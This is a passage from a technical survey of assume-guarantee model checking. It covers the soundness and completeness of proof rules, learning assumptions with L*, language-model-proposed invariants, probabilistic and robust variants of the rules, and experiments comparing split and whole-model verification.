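The rule is unsound for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For example, the two copying modules could instead have the specifications "x is 1 infinitely often" and "y is 1 infinitely often". If y is 1 infinitely often, then so is x, because P1 copies y into x, and the reverse holds for the other module. Both premises are therefore true, but the conclusion is false because both variables start at 0 and stay there. Alur and Henzinger give a counterexample with the same two goals. The induction fails because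 no finite run violates "infinitely often", so there is no first round in which a specification is violated.

Their repaired rule breaks the circularity by letting the check of P2 use only the safety part of Q1, while the check of P1 may use all of Q2. The copying modules then fail the check of P2, because y may stay at 0 without the guarantee that x is ever 1.

### The weakest assumption

To use the basic rule, the engineer has to find an assumption weak enough that M1 satisfies it but strong enough that M2 satisfies G under it.

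For a given M2, goal G and set of shared actions, the weakest assumption permits exactly those sequences of shared actions under which M2 cannot violate G. M1 and M2 together therefore satisfy G if and only if M1 satisfies this assumption. For the device, the weakest assumption permits every sequence of `warn` and `shutdown` that does not begin with `shutdown`. This includes sequences with two warnings in a row, which the controller never produces. The device cannot take part in a second warning, so such a sequence cannot lead to a failure.

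An algorithm can compute the weakest assumption directly from M2 and G. But this assumption covers every possible M1, and a smaller automaton may be enough for a particular M1.

### Learning an assumption with L*

Păsăreanu and colleagues search for such an automaton with L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns an unknown finite automaton from queries. The target is the weakest assumption, and a model checker supplies the answers:

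1. L* makes membership queries, each about whether the weakest assumption permits a particular sequence of shared actions. The model checker runs M2 on that sequence and answers yes if M2 cannot violate G.
2. L* records the answers in a table and builds the smallest automaton that fits them. This is the candidate assumption.
3. The model checker tests whether M2 satisfies G under the candidate. If not, the candidate is too weak, and L* receives the sequence that led to the violation as a counterexample.
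4. If M2 passes, the model checker tests whether M1 satisfies the candidate. If it does, both premises hold and the proof is complete.
5. If M1 violates the candidate, the model checker runs M2 on the sequence that M1 produced. If M2 can then violate G, the combined system has a real error. If it cannot, the candidate was wrong to exclude the sequence, and L* receives it as a counterexample.

For the controller and the device, the first queries show that the empty sequence and `warn` are safe, while `shutdown` and longer sequences that begin with it are not. The smallest automaton consistent with these answers permits any number of warnings but no shutdown. The device never fails under this candidate assumption, but the controller violates it with the sequence `warn`, `shutdown`. The model checker finds that the device cannot fail on that sequence, so the candidate was too strong. L* then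 distinguishes the state before the first warning from the state after it. The second candidate excludes only sequences that begin with `shutdown`, and both premises hold. The whole search takes eleven different membership queries.

If a controller sometimes omitted the warning, its first shared action could be `shutdown`. The device may fail on that sequence, so step 5 would report a real error.

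The loop always ends. Let n be the number of states in the smallest deterministic automaton for the weakest assumption. Each candidate has more states than the one before, and every wrong candidate has fewer than n, so L* proposes at most n − 1 wrong candidates. If L* reaches the weakest assumption, M2 passes by definition, and any violation by M1 is a real error. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' example of a communication channel, the loop needed two candidates. After they replaced one module with a more permissive version, it needed four, and the last was the weakest assumption.

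The number of membership queries grows in proportion to

kn² + n log m,

where k is the number of shared actions and m the length of the longest counterexample. Both k and n can be very large. The automaton has to be deterministic, and if M2 makes internal choices that are invisible from outside, n can be exponential in the number of M2's states.

The number of actions is a problem when modules communicate through variables. Nam and Alur, in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, treat each combination of values as one letter of the alphabet, so twenty true-or-false variables give about a million letters. They store the table and the candidates as BDDs, and choose the modules automatically by dividing the variables into groups of similar size with few connections between them. The method performed poorly on some of their examples, where the assumption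 still needed too many states.

Păsăreanu and colleagues reduce the alphabet instead. Their program starts with a few shared actions and adds others when a counterexample shows they matter. With two clients and a server that share eight actions, the full alphabet led to an assumption with eight states, although a much smaller assumption was enough. A reduced alphabet makes step 5 less reliable, because a sequence stripped of some actions may match a violation that the full system cannot produce. The program must therefore retest apparent errors with the missing actions restored.

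### Complete rules and large assumptions

A proof rule is sound if it never proves anything false. It is complete if, whenever the conclusion is true, some choice of assumptions makes all the premises true. The basic rule is trivially complete because M1 can serve as its own assumption. M1 satisfies itself, but the second premise then requires checking M1 and M2 together, which is the whole-model check the rule was meant to avoid.

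Sometimes every usable assumption about a module is about as large as the module itself. Suppose M1 sends 1,000 ticks and then a shutdown, while M2 counts the ticks and fails if the shutdown comes after any other number. An assumption that M1 satisfies must permit a shutdown after 1,000 ticks. If its automaton were in the same state after 300 ticks and after 400, it would also permit a shutdown after 900, and M2 would fail. The automaton therefore needs a separate state for every count from 0 to 1,000, which makes it about as large as M1. Splitting a system helps when the modules do complicated things internally and little of that matters at the interface.

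*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) shows that several published rules are incomplete, meaning that they cannot prove certain true properties, and derives a circular rule that is both sound and complete. The auxiliary conditions in its proofs need to mention only the interface between the processes. The paper also gives a straightforward way to convert circular proofs into non-circular ones and back, so the choice between them may affect convenience more than what an engineer can prove.

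### Proposals from language models

L* uses only the answers to its queries. A language model can also use variable names, comments and general knowledge of how such designs work. Its proposals may be false, but they cannot lead to a false proof as long as a sound checker verifies every premise. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) summarizes this as "agents propose, solvers verify". Its tool gives each function in a program a contract, which acts as an assume-guarantee obligation. When the checker finds a counterexample that could not occur in practice, the tool refines the contract and passes the change on to connected functions. The checks cover only runs up to a bounded length.

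Most of the measured success rates are for a related task, finding inductive invariants. An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step and implies the goal. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) connects the two tasks by using assume-guarantee reasoning to find invariants.

*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model inside the IC3 loop. Each time IC3 finds a state that leads to a violation, the model proposes conditions that exclude it, and model checkers test them. With Claude Opus 4.6, the method found invariants for all 29 protocols in the benchmark, and a proof system confirmed that they hold for any number of participants. When the same model proposed whole invariants, with the checker's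 results as feedback, it solved 23. On a protocol for committing transactions, this approach failed after 44 attempts, while the IC3 version needed two calls to the model and 171 seconds. A failed check of a whole invariant does not show which of its many conditions is wrong.

The advantage over older methods was smaller. IC3PO, which does not use a language model, solved 26 of the 29 protocols and was often faster.

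*Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) used six language models to propose auxiliary conditions for hardware designs, and a checker then searched these for a valid proof. Between them, the models solved 98 of 109 tasks, or 90 per cent. Excluding tasks that were worked examples in the prompts, or variants of them, the rate was 84 per cent. The best model, Claude 4.7 Opus, solved 94 tasks when it could respond to feedback. About 80 per cent of its proposals held for the first 30 steps, but only a third were inductive on their own.

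Peled and colleagues also selected 31 tasks that at least one of three leading model checkers could not prove within ten minutes. Their method solved 27 of them within the time limits. But when each model checker had an hour, there was only one task that none of the three could solve, so the language models mostly added another way to solve problems that some existing tool could already solve.

In *CIll*, Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) started with 222 checks of whether three processor designs follow the RISC-V instruction set, and kept the 76 that conventional model checkers had not proved in five hours. With invariants from ChatGPT-5.2, their tool proved all 43 checks on two of the processors, though one check took longer than the time limit. The checks of multiplication and division used simpler substitute operations, and the tool failed on the original operations. It proved none of the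 33 checks on the third processor. That processor handles numbers one bit at a time, so an error may take almost 100 clock cycles to appear.

The tool of Su and colleagues also uses circular reasoning, proving each condition under the assumption that all the others hold. This is sound for the same reason as the circular rule for Reactive Modules. The conditions are safety properties, so if any failed, there would be a first step at which one did, and all the others would have held until then.

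Similar methods work for systems described by equations of motion, where the proof is a certificate, such as a function showing that the system never leaves a safe region. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates, and a solver or the proof assistant Lean checks them. The method verified 77.1 per cent of the instances in its benchmark.

These success rates do not measure how well language models can write assumptions that fit several modules together. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, where models had to write specifications that hold across two to five interacting functions in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For 300 programs and 13 models, the project's website reports 99 per cent correct syntax but only 7 per cent successful verification. The benchmark predates the models of late 2026,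 which may do better.

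## Theorems on checking probabilistic modules separately

The proof in the last section that the device never fails relied on a controller that always warns first. The original controller omits the warning with probability 0.2, so both the assumption and the goal are false for it. It still warns first with probability 0.8, and the combined system avoids failure with probability 0.98. To derive the second probability from the first without combining the modules, we need a rule for assumptions that hold only with some probability.

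### How a scheduler links modules

For a module without probabilities, a list of the action sequences it can produce is enough to work out which sequences are possible when it runs alongside other modules. A list is not enough for a probabilistic module, even if it gives every probability distribution over action sequences that the module can produce.

Suppose a coin module and a guesser module share the action `start`. During `start`, the coin lands on heads or tails with probability 1/2 each, then shows the result. The guesser announces "heads" or "tails". An early guesser fixes its guess during `start`, while a late guesser fixes it only when announcing it. The models don't specify the guess, so a scheduler chooses it, possibly at random.

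Taken alone, the two guessers are equivalent. A scheduler can make either of them announce heads with any probability from 0 to 1. When combined with the coin, the early guesser is right with probability at most 1/2, because its guess is fixed before the coin lands. The late guesser can be right with probability 1, because a scheduler of the whole system can pick the matching guess after the coin lands.

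A trace distribution is a probability distribution over sequences of actions. Module A refines module B in the trace-based sense if B can produce every trace distribution that A can. Roberto Segala showed in 1995 that parallel composition does not preserve this kind of refinement. For example, the late guesser refines the early one, but the late guesser with the coin does not refine the early guesser with the coin. It is therefore unsound to replace a probabilistic module with a simpler one just because the simpler one has all the same trace distributions.

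Some researchers have responded by restricting the models. A probabilistic version of Reactive Modules from 2001 requires all modules to move in step, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that no algorithm is known for checking its refinement relation. Another idea is to let each module's choices depend only on what that module can observe, which would stop the late guesser from copying the coin. However, *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) notes that such restrictions make even reachability problems undecidable, so no algorithm can solve them all.

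### Probabilistic triples and the asymmetric rule

In 2010, Kwiatkowska and colleagues published a method that restricts neither the schedulers nor the way modules combine. Its assumptions and goals are safety properties with probability bounds. The basic statement is a triple, written

⟨A⟩≥p M ⟨G⟩≥q.

An assume-guarantee statement about a module M means that every scheduler of M under which the assumption A holds with probability at least p also makes the guarantee G hold with probability at least q. If A includes actions that M lacks, each state of M first gets a loop for each of those actions, so that they can occur at any time without changing M's state.

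The triple is a condition on schedulers, not on single runs. A scheduler may violate A in a fraction 1 − p of the runs, and the bound q must also account for failures in those runs.

The asymmetric rule has two premises:

1. M1 satisfies A with probability at least p under every scheduler.
2. The triple ⟨A⟩≥p M2 ⟨G⟩≥q holds.

The conclusion is that M1 and M2 together satisfy G with probability at least q under every scheduler. The rule requires A to use only actions of M1, and G to use only actions of M2 and actions in A.

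### Projecting a scheduler onto one module

The proof has to turn a scheduler σ of the combined system into a scheduler of a single module. This is called projection. Let h be a history of M2, meaning the states and actions that M2 has gone through so far. The projected scheduler σ₂ picks action a after h with probability

σ₂(h, a) = Pr(M2 follows h and then takes a) / Pr(M2 follows h),

where both probabilities refer to the combined system under σ. This conditional-probability form comes from Mertens and colleagues, who show that it agrees with the more complicated definition in the earlier papers.

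In the running example, the combined system has only one scheduler. In the device's initial state, that scheduler's projection onto the device picks `warn` with probability 0.8 and `shutdown` with probability 0.2, so the controller's random draw becomes a random choice by the device's scheduler.

A property that mentions only M2's actions has the same probability in the combined system under σ as in M2 under σ₂, the projection of σ onto M2. The proof is by induction on the length of the history h. Extending h by an action a multiplies its probability by σ₂(h, a) and by M2's own transition probability, and the product is the same in both models. But projection loses the dependence between modules. If a scheduler makes the late guesser copy the coin, the scheduler's projection onto the guesser makes it announce heads half the time.

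To prove the rule, we project an arbitrary scheduler of the combined system onto each module. Under the projection onto M1, A holds with probability at least p by the first premise, so it does in the combined system too. Under the projection onto M2 with the extra loops for A's actions, A again has probability at least p. By the second premise, G then has probability at least q there, and therefore also in the combined system.

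Under a projected scheduler, a module may stop taking steps, because the rest of the system may never involve it again. Stopping cannot violate a safety property, so the check of M1 can ignore this possibility, but the triple for M2 has to include it.

Mertens and colleagues found a mistake in the 2013 version of the theory, which defined a safety property as a set of infinite sequences. Suppose the property is that action a occurs at most once, and a scheduler performs only some unrelated action forever. The sequence of relevant actions is then empty, so it counts as a violation because it is not infinite. Mertens and colleagues give two small modules for which the rule, read literally, proves something false. The rule is correct if safety properties also include finite sequences.

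### The second premise as a linear program

Ordinary model checking can verify the first premise. The second involves two probabilities, because it fails exactly when M2 has a scheduler for which the probability of violating A is at most 1 − p and the probability of violating G is greater than 1 − q. Searching for a scheduler that meets several such bounds is called multi-objective model checking.

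The program first combines M2 with the automata for A and G, so that each state records whether a violation of either has occurred. It then solves a linear program with one unknown y(s, a) for each state s and action a, which stands for the expected number of times the scheduler takes a in s. The unknowns have to satisfy

Σₐ y(s, a) ≤ init(s) + Σ y(s′, a′) · P(s′, a′, s) for every state s,

where init(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for the others. In words, the scheduler cannot leave a state more often than it arrives there. The sign is "≤" because the scheduler may stop.

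A run can violate A for the first time only once, so the expected number of first violations equals the probability that a run violates A. This expected number is a weighted sum of the unknowns, and the program constrains it to be at most 1 − p. The program maximises the corresponding sum for G subject to these constraints. The triple holds if the maximum is at most 1 − q.

For the device, two unknowns matter. Let w be the probability that the scheduler starts with `warn`, and u the probability that it starts with `shutdown`. The assumption A is "warned before shutdown", with p = 0.8. The linear program is

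maximise 0.1 · u, subject to w + u ≤ 1, u ≤ 0.2 and w, u ≥ 0.

The maximum is 0.02, at u = 0.2. The controller satisfies A with probability 0.8, so both premises hold with q = 0.98. This proves the same bound as the whole-model check without combining the two modules.

If the controller warned first with probability only 0.7, the constraint would be u ≤ 0.3, the maximum would be 0.03 and the proven bound would be 0.97. In general, the proven bound is q = 1 − 0.1 · (1 − p) = 0.9 + 0.1p, where p is the assumed probability that the controller warns first. With no assumption, p = 0 and the bound is 0.9.

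An engineer therefore has to choose only the property A. The model checker computes the lowest probability with which M1 satisfies A, uses it as p, and obtains the best q from the linear program. The same calculation can find the p needed for a required q. If the combined system has to avoid failure with probability 0.995, the controller must warn first with probability at least 0.95.

The bound q may be lower than the true probability, since A does not describe everything about M1. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore also compute an upper bound, using the worst scheduler for M2 found by the linear program. Fixing M2's choices to follow this scheduler usually makes M2 much smaller. The model checker can then combine it with M1 and compute the probability of G, which is the upper bound. The worst case for the full system lies between the two bounds.

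Checking the second premise takes time polynomial in the size of M2 combined with the two automata. A later version uses value iteration instead of linear programming and tends to be faster in practice.

### Expected times and costs

Kwiatkowska and colleagues extended the rule in 2013 to liveness properties and to expected totals, such as time or energy. In their example, a machine performs two jobs. A fast job takes one second but fails with probability 0.1 and must be repeated, while a slow job takes three seconds and never fails. A separate controller requests a slow job first with probability 0.5, and only fast jobs after that.

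The assumption is that the controller never switches the machine off and requests at most 0.5 slow jobs on average. A fast job takes 1/0.9 = 10/9 seconds on average, so two fast jobs take 20/9 seconds. Making one of them slow adds 3 − 10/9 = 17/9 seconds. The expected total is therefore at most 20/9 + 0.5 · 17/9 = 19/6, or about 3.2 seconds.

These properties depend on whether each module keeps taking steps. A machine that never gets another step finishes no more jobs, even though nothing in its own model causes this. The extended rule therefore covers only fair schedulers, under which every module takes infinitely many steps with probability 1. The projection of a fair scheduler onto a module never leaves that module stopped.

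### Mutual dependence and independence

Like the non-probabilistic rule, the asymmetric rule extends to a chain of modules. But sometimes M1 satisfies A only with help from M2. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a circular rule with three premises for this case:

1. M2 satisfies A2 with probability at least p2.
2. The triple ⟨A2⟩≥p2 M1 ⟨A1⟩≥p1 holds.
3. The triple ⟨A1⟩≥p1 M2 ⟨G⟩≥q holds.

It again follows that the combined system satisfies G with probability at least q. For example, suppose the controller can warn a device only after the device has reported that it is switched on. The report fails to arrive with probability 0.05, and the controller then shuts the device down without a warning. If the report arrives, the controller still omits the warning with probability 0.2. The controller therefore warns first with probability at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the system avoids failure with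 probability at least 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.976.

This rule begins by checking M2 without assumptions, although it is called circular. Its proof applies the asymmetric rule to the first two premises and then projects the scheduler onto M2 again. Alur and Henzinger's rule, in which each module relies on the other from the start, needed a proof by induction over time.

These rules can give weak bounds for independent modules. Suppose n modules each toss a fair coin, and the goal is for at least one coin to land on heads. Each module alone guarantees this with probability only 1/2, and without using independence, 1/2 is also the best lower bound for all of them together. The true probability is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is about 0.999 for ten coins.

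There is a separate rule for modules that share no actions. If M1 satisfies G1 with probability at least q1, and M2 satisfies G2 with probability at least q2, then at least one of the two goals holds with probability at least

q1 + q2 − q1 · q2.

A scheduler can let M2's choices depend on what has happened in M1, but whatever has happened there, M2 still violates G2 with probability at most 1 − q2. The probability that both goals fail is therefore at most (1 − q1)(1 − q2).

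The published rule is unsound when it includes an assumption about each module, which it allows. Suppose two modules can each freely choose a good or a bad action, and each module's assumption and goal are the same: the bad action does not occur, with probability at least 0.5. Both triples are then trivially true, and the rule implies that at least one module avoids the bad action with probability at least 0.75. But a scheduler can toss one fair coin and make both modules act badly on tails. Both assumptions then hold, but the probability that at least one module avoids the bad action is only 0.5.

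### True bounds that the rule cannot prove

The basic rule was complete in the non-probabilistic case because M1 could serve as its own assumption. The probabilistic rule is incomplete because bounds on safety properties cannot fully describe a module.

For example, the early guesser and the coin fail to match with probability at least 1/2, but the asymmetric rule cannot prove this with the guesser as M1 and the coin as M2, however many safety properties the assumption combines. The late guesser has the same trace distributions as the early one, so it satisfies the same assumptions, and any proof for the early guesser would prove the same bound for the late one. But the late guesser can match the coin every time, so a sound rule cannot prove that bound. Swapping the guesser and the coin does not help, because a scheduler of the early guesser can then pick the coin's results to match the guess.

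One remedy is an assumption that keeps more of the module's structure. *Leveraging Weighted Automata in Compositional Reasoning about Concurrent Probabilistic Systems* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2015) uses automata whose transition weights need not sum to one. Each weight must be at least as large as the corresponding probability in M1. The failure probability is a sum of products of probabilities, one product for each failing run, so larger weights cannot lower it. For example, raising the weight of an omitted warning from 0.2 to 0.25 gives an upper bound of 0.025 on the failure probability.

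This rule is complete because M1's own probabilities are valid weights. The program stores the weights in an MTBDD, which a variant of L* learns. If rounding the weights up makes many of them equal, this MTBDD can be much smaller than the one for M1.

The other remedy compares modules state by state. One state simulates another if it can match each of the other's transitions. A matching transition has the same action and, for every set of next states, gives the states that simulate some member of the set at least as much probability as the original transition gives the set. The late guesser simulates the early one, but the early guesser does not simulate the late one, because it cannot announce the opposite guess once it has fixed its own.

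M ⪯ N means that N's initial state simulates M's. Parallel composition preserves simulation, so the following assume-guarantee rule is sound: if M1 ⪯ A and M2 ‖ A ⪯ G, then M1 ‖ M2 ⪯ G. The assumption A and the goal G are also probabilistic automata. The rule is complete because, whenever M1 ‖ M2 ⪯ G holds, choosing M1 as A satisfies both premises. The goal can also be a PCTL formula that expresses a safety property.

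*Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke, 2012) automates the search for the assumption A with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The first candidate is a coarse version of M1, and the program refines it whenever a counterexample is impossible in M1. A counterexample to simulation may need to be a whole tree of runs with their probabilities.

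An assumption can fail the simulation condition even when the modules behave alike in the relevant environments. Kwiatkowska and colleagues think the condition is often too strict to save much work in practice. Their rule cannot prove every true bound, but it covers more kinds of goals, including expected costs.

### Probabilities with unknown values

So far, every probability has been a known number. In practice, the 0.1 for an unwarned device might be an estimate from a thousand test shutdowns, a hundred of which failed. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.08 to 0.12. At 0.12, with the controller unchanged, the system would avoid failure with probability 0.976, below the 0.98 proved earlier.

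In 2025, Mertens and colleagues extended the rules to models whose probabilities are formulas with unknown parameters. Each premise holds for a region of parameter values, and the conclusion holds where the regions overlap. Suppose the controller omits the warning with probability x, and an unwarned device fails with probability y. The controller satisfies the assumption "warned before shutdown with probability at least 0.8" if x ≤ 0.2. Under that assumption, the device satisfies the guarantee with q = 0.98 if y ≤ 0.1. The 0.98 bound therefore holds whenever x ≤ 0.2 and y ≤ 0.1.

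The exact condition is xy ≤ 0.02, which also permits x = 0.02 and y = 1. A different assumption would cover that case, but each fixed p covers only one rectangle of (x, y) values. In an example by Mertens and colleagues, the rule proves a bound only when one parameter is at most 0.1, although the bound holds whenever that parameter is at most 1/9, whatever the value of the other.

They also prove a rule for monotonicity. If raising a parameter never lowers the probability of a property in either module, under any fixed scheduler, then raising it never lowers that probability in the combined system. The rule requires that the parameter not change which transitions are possible. With monotonicity, the analyst has to check only the worst end of the parameter's range.

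In the example, the rule can show that the failure probability rises with y, but not that it rises with x. This is because the check on the controller alone has to allow `fail` to occur at any point, including cases where it occurs only after a warning, and such failures become rarer as x increases.

### Probabilities that can vary during a run

A parameter has one value throughout a run and everywhere in the model. Some probabilities may change from one step to the next, for example when lighting affects a camera. A robust model gives each action a set of possible distributions for the next state, such as all those whose probabilities lie within given intervals. Each time the action occurs, the system follows one distribution from the set, and whatever picks it is called "nature". A worst-case result holds for every nature and every scheduler.

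In 2026, Mertens and colleagues proved that the asymmetric and circular rules hold for safety properties of robust models if nature's choice may depend on the whole history and each set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Intervals are convex.

The proof turns nature's choices into scheduler choices. If an action's set of distributions has finitely many corners, the proof replaces the action with one action for each corner. A scheduler that picks among them at random can produce any distribution in the set. The result is an ordinary probabilistic automaton, so the earlier theorems apply.

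The combination of two convex modules may not be convex. Suppose two independent sensors each fail in a shared step with a probability between 0 and 0.2. In an equal mixture of the case where neither can fail and the case where each fails with probability 0.2, each sensor fails with probability 0.1 and both fail together with probability 0.02. Independent sensors that each fail with probability 0.1 would fail together with probability only 0.01, so the combined model does not contain this mixture. Mertens and colleagues therefore add all such mixtures to the combined model. The larger model includes every behaviour of the original, so any bound proved for it also holds for the original.

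#### Uncertainty fixed once and for all

The rule can fail if nature has to pick one distribution for each state and action and keep it. Suppose a module turns left with an unknown probability r between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise turns right. With r fixed, the probability of turning left and then right is r(1 − r), which is at most 0.25. In the combined model, however, the other module may change state between the two turns, so that they start from different combined states. Nature may then use r = 0.9 for the first turn and r = 0.1 for the second, which gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

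If r is one unknown constant, a parametric model avoids this problem because it uses the same value in every combined state. Letting nature choose r based on the history is also safe, since this includes every constant value, but the single-module check must then also allow for 0.81.

#### Sets with gaps

The rule can also fail for sets that are not convex. Suppose M2 allows either x or y, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 or the reverse, but nothing in between. M1 first tosses a fair coin and permits only x or only y depending on the result, so each occurs with probability at most 0.5.

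Under these two assumed bounds, M2 alone produces x or y with a total probability of at most 0.6, because whichever setting nature picks, one output has probability at most 0.1 and the assumption limits the other to 0.5. In the combined system, nature can pick the setting after the coin toss to favour whichever output M1 permits, which raises the total to 0.9.

An analyst who pools data from two types of hardware might get a set of values with a gap in it. Adding all the values in the gap makes the set convex and the rule sound, but weakens the bound.

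#### Interval arithmetic

A common shortcut for combining interval models is to multiply the endpoints of the intervals, which gives each combined transition its own interval. This ignores how the probabilities depend on each other. In an example by Mertens and colleagues, one module enters a certain state with probability at most 0.9. In the combined model, two transitions lead to that state, with upper limits of 0.45 and 0.9. The intervals allow these transitions to have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.9, for a total of 0.95, which exceeds the module's limit of 0.9.

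A bound that the rule proves may therefore be false for the model that the shortcut produces, but it still holds for the combined model without the shortcut, as long as nature's choices may depend on the history. So a split check is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a whole-model check that uses interval arithmetic.

#### Choosing a model for estimated probabilities

The choice between these models depends on why a probability is uncertain. If a component's failure rate is fixed but has been estimated from a limited sample, a parameter describes it best. If the rate may change with conditions during a run, intervals with a history-dependent nature are appropriate. These intervals also cover the fixed rate, so an analyst who is unsure can use them.

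Combining separate estimates also lowers the guaranteed confidence in the result. Suppose the engineer observes 1,000 shutdowns by the controller, 200 of them without a warning. The 95 per cent interval for the omission probability is then about 0.18 to 0.23. Using the upper ends of both intervals, the engineer calculates that the system avoids failure with probability at least 1 − 0.23 × 0.12, or about 0.972. Each interval has a 0.05 probability of missing the true value, so the guaranteed confidence that both are right is only 90 per cent. With ten modules, each interval would need a confidence level of 99 per cent for the same overall guarantee.

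Mertens and colleagues have not implemented their rules. An implementation would need efficient multi-objective algorithms for models with parameters and uncertainty sets, but existing methods for parametric models mostly handle one objective at a time.

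## Timing experiments that compare split and whole-model checks

With a sound assume-guarantee rule, a split check gives a correct result but doesn't necessarily save time, because a person or program has to find an assumption and the model checker then has to test it. Three research groups have checked the same systems both ways, and their results disagree.

### Every way of dividing a system in two

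In the broadest comparison, *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) took a set of concurrent systems and properties and considered every way of dividing each system into two parts. They enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks, then used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, to compare the largest sizes that split and whole-model checks could handle. The split check could handle a larger system in only a few cases, and then only a few sizes larger.

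A program generated the assumptions for the study, using a learning algorithm that Cobleigh (2007) presents in *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning*, because writing them by hand for every split would have taken far too long. In an earlier conference version, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke called the result preliminary but wrote that it "raises doubts about the usefulness" of the method.

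Timing experiments that test only a few model sizes can still cover a wide range of state counts. If each extra task multiplies the number of states by five, three extra tasks make the model 125 times as large. But that range doesn't help much if the real system has fifty tasks and the whole-model check stops at ten.

The size of the parts also helps explain the result. When a system consists mainly of n similar tasks, one side of any two-way split contains at least half of them, so the state space of the larger part still grows exponentially with n. If a model checker can handle six tasks at once, a two-way split would raise that limit to only about twelve, even if the assumption required no extra computation.

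Because the study covered all two-way splits, an unlucky choice of split cannot explain the poor result. An engineer choosing a split would probably do worse, since a system with n parts has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 two-way splits, or 511 for ten parts, and most may be useless. The study leaves open whether dividing the system into more than two pieces, or using assumptions written by people who understand the design, would work better.

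### Assumptions written by experts

Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) wrote their assumptions by hand in *You Assume, We Guarantee*. They used Mocha, a tool for Reactive Modules, to prove that two detailed designs implement simpler specifications. One design was a sliding-window protocol, which can send several messages before the first is acknowledged. The other was Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor execute instructions out of order.

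The experiments measured size in latches, which are bits that a module carries from one round to the next. A model with k latches has up to 2ᵏ states.

| Design | Latches in the whole model | Result of the whole-model check | Lemmas in the split proof | Latches per lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window protocol, window size 12 | 110 | failed | 13 | 15 to 75 |
| Tomasulo's algorithm, 4 registers | 67 | failed | 11 | 0 to 35 |

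The largest lemma for the protocol has 35 fewer latches than the whole model, so its upper limit on states is about 34 billion times smaller. But the number of latches is only a rough guide to difficulty. The whole-model check of Tomasulo's algorithm failed with 67 latches, while Mocha proved two lemmas about the protocol with 75 latches each. The comparison also doesn't include running times or the time spent writing the assumptions.

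A smaller example, a processor pipeline with three stages, shows what that work involved. The stages fetch the operands, compute the result and write it to a register. The specification executes each instruction in a single round. Henzinger and colleagues first tried to prove that the pipeline's output module was correct using only existing parts of the two models. The proof failed because nothing constrained the register contents that the module read. They added the register file, but then nothing constrained the values written to it. They kept adding modules until the lemma contained the entire pipeline, so splitting the proof had almost no benefit.

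They then wrote three modules, which they call abstraction modules. One specifies that, unless the pipeline is stalled, the first operand equals the current value of the corresponding specification register. This single line replaces the pipeline's forwarding logic, which searches for results that have been computed but not yet written back. Another module specifies that the pipeline's registers always contain what the specification's registers contained two rounds earlier. With these additions, every lemma had a smaller state space than the original problem.

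Henzinger and colleagues concluded that success "depends critically on the construction of suitable abstraction modules". L* would have had difficulty finding the same assumption from the pipeline's inputs and outputs alone, because its automaton would need different states for different register contents. The hand-written module avoids needing these states by referring directly to the specification's registers.

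### Consensus and network addresses

The rules for probabilistic modules have produced much larger savings in some cases. Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested them on two protocols in 2010, again with hand-written assumptions. They used a PC with 2 GB of memory, stopped any run after 24 hours, and ran the whole-model checks with the fastest available PRISM engine.

In the first protocol, two or three processes must agree on a value. They proceed in rounds, each with its own shared coin, a small random protocol with a parameter K. The error probability is the largest probability that the processes have not decided by round R. The split check analyses the coins separately and combines the results with the rule for independent modules. It then uses the combined bound as an assumption about the coins when it checks the processes.

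The second protocol, Zeroconf, lets a new device choose its own network address. The device sends K probes to find out whether another device is already using the address. The two components are the new device and the existing network, and the proof uses the circular rule. An error occurs if the device takes an address already in use or, in the version with a deadline, isn't configured by time T.

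The table shows nine of the twenty models.

| Model | States in the whole model | Whole check (s) | Split check (s) | Error probability, whole | Error bound, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 2 processes, R = 5, K = 20 | 671,894 | 1,347 | 8.8 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Consensus, 3 processes, R = 3, K = 2 | 1,418,545 | 18,971 | 29.6 | 0.229092 | 0.229092 |
| Consensus, 3 processes, R = 4, K = 2 | 150,487,585 | 78,955 | 376.1 | 0.052483 | 0.052483 |
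| Consensus, 3 processes, R = 4, K = 20 | 2,028,200,209 | out of memory | 471.9 | none | 0.000623 |
| Zeroconf, K = 2 | 91,041 | 39.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Zeroconf, K = 4 | 313,541 | 103.9 | 21.9 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Zeroconf, K = 8 | 1,892,952 | 592.2 | 107.6 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zeroconf with deadline, K = 2, T = 10 | 665,567 | 46.3 | 89.0 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
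| Zeroconf with deadline, K = 4, T = 14 | 2,288,771 | 128.3 | 430.6 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The split check was faster for sixteen of the twenty models, including four consensus models that PRISM could build but not check because two hit the time limit and two ran out of memory. For the consensus model with 150 million states, the split check took about six minutes, compared with 22 hours for the whole-model check. The split check was slower on all four Zeroconf models with a deadline, taking about 1.9 to 3.4 times as long.

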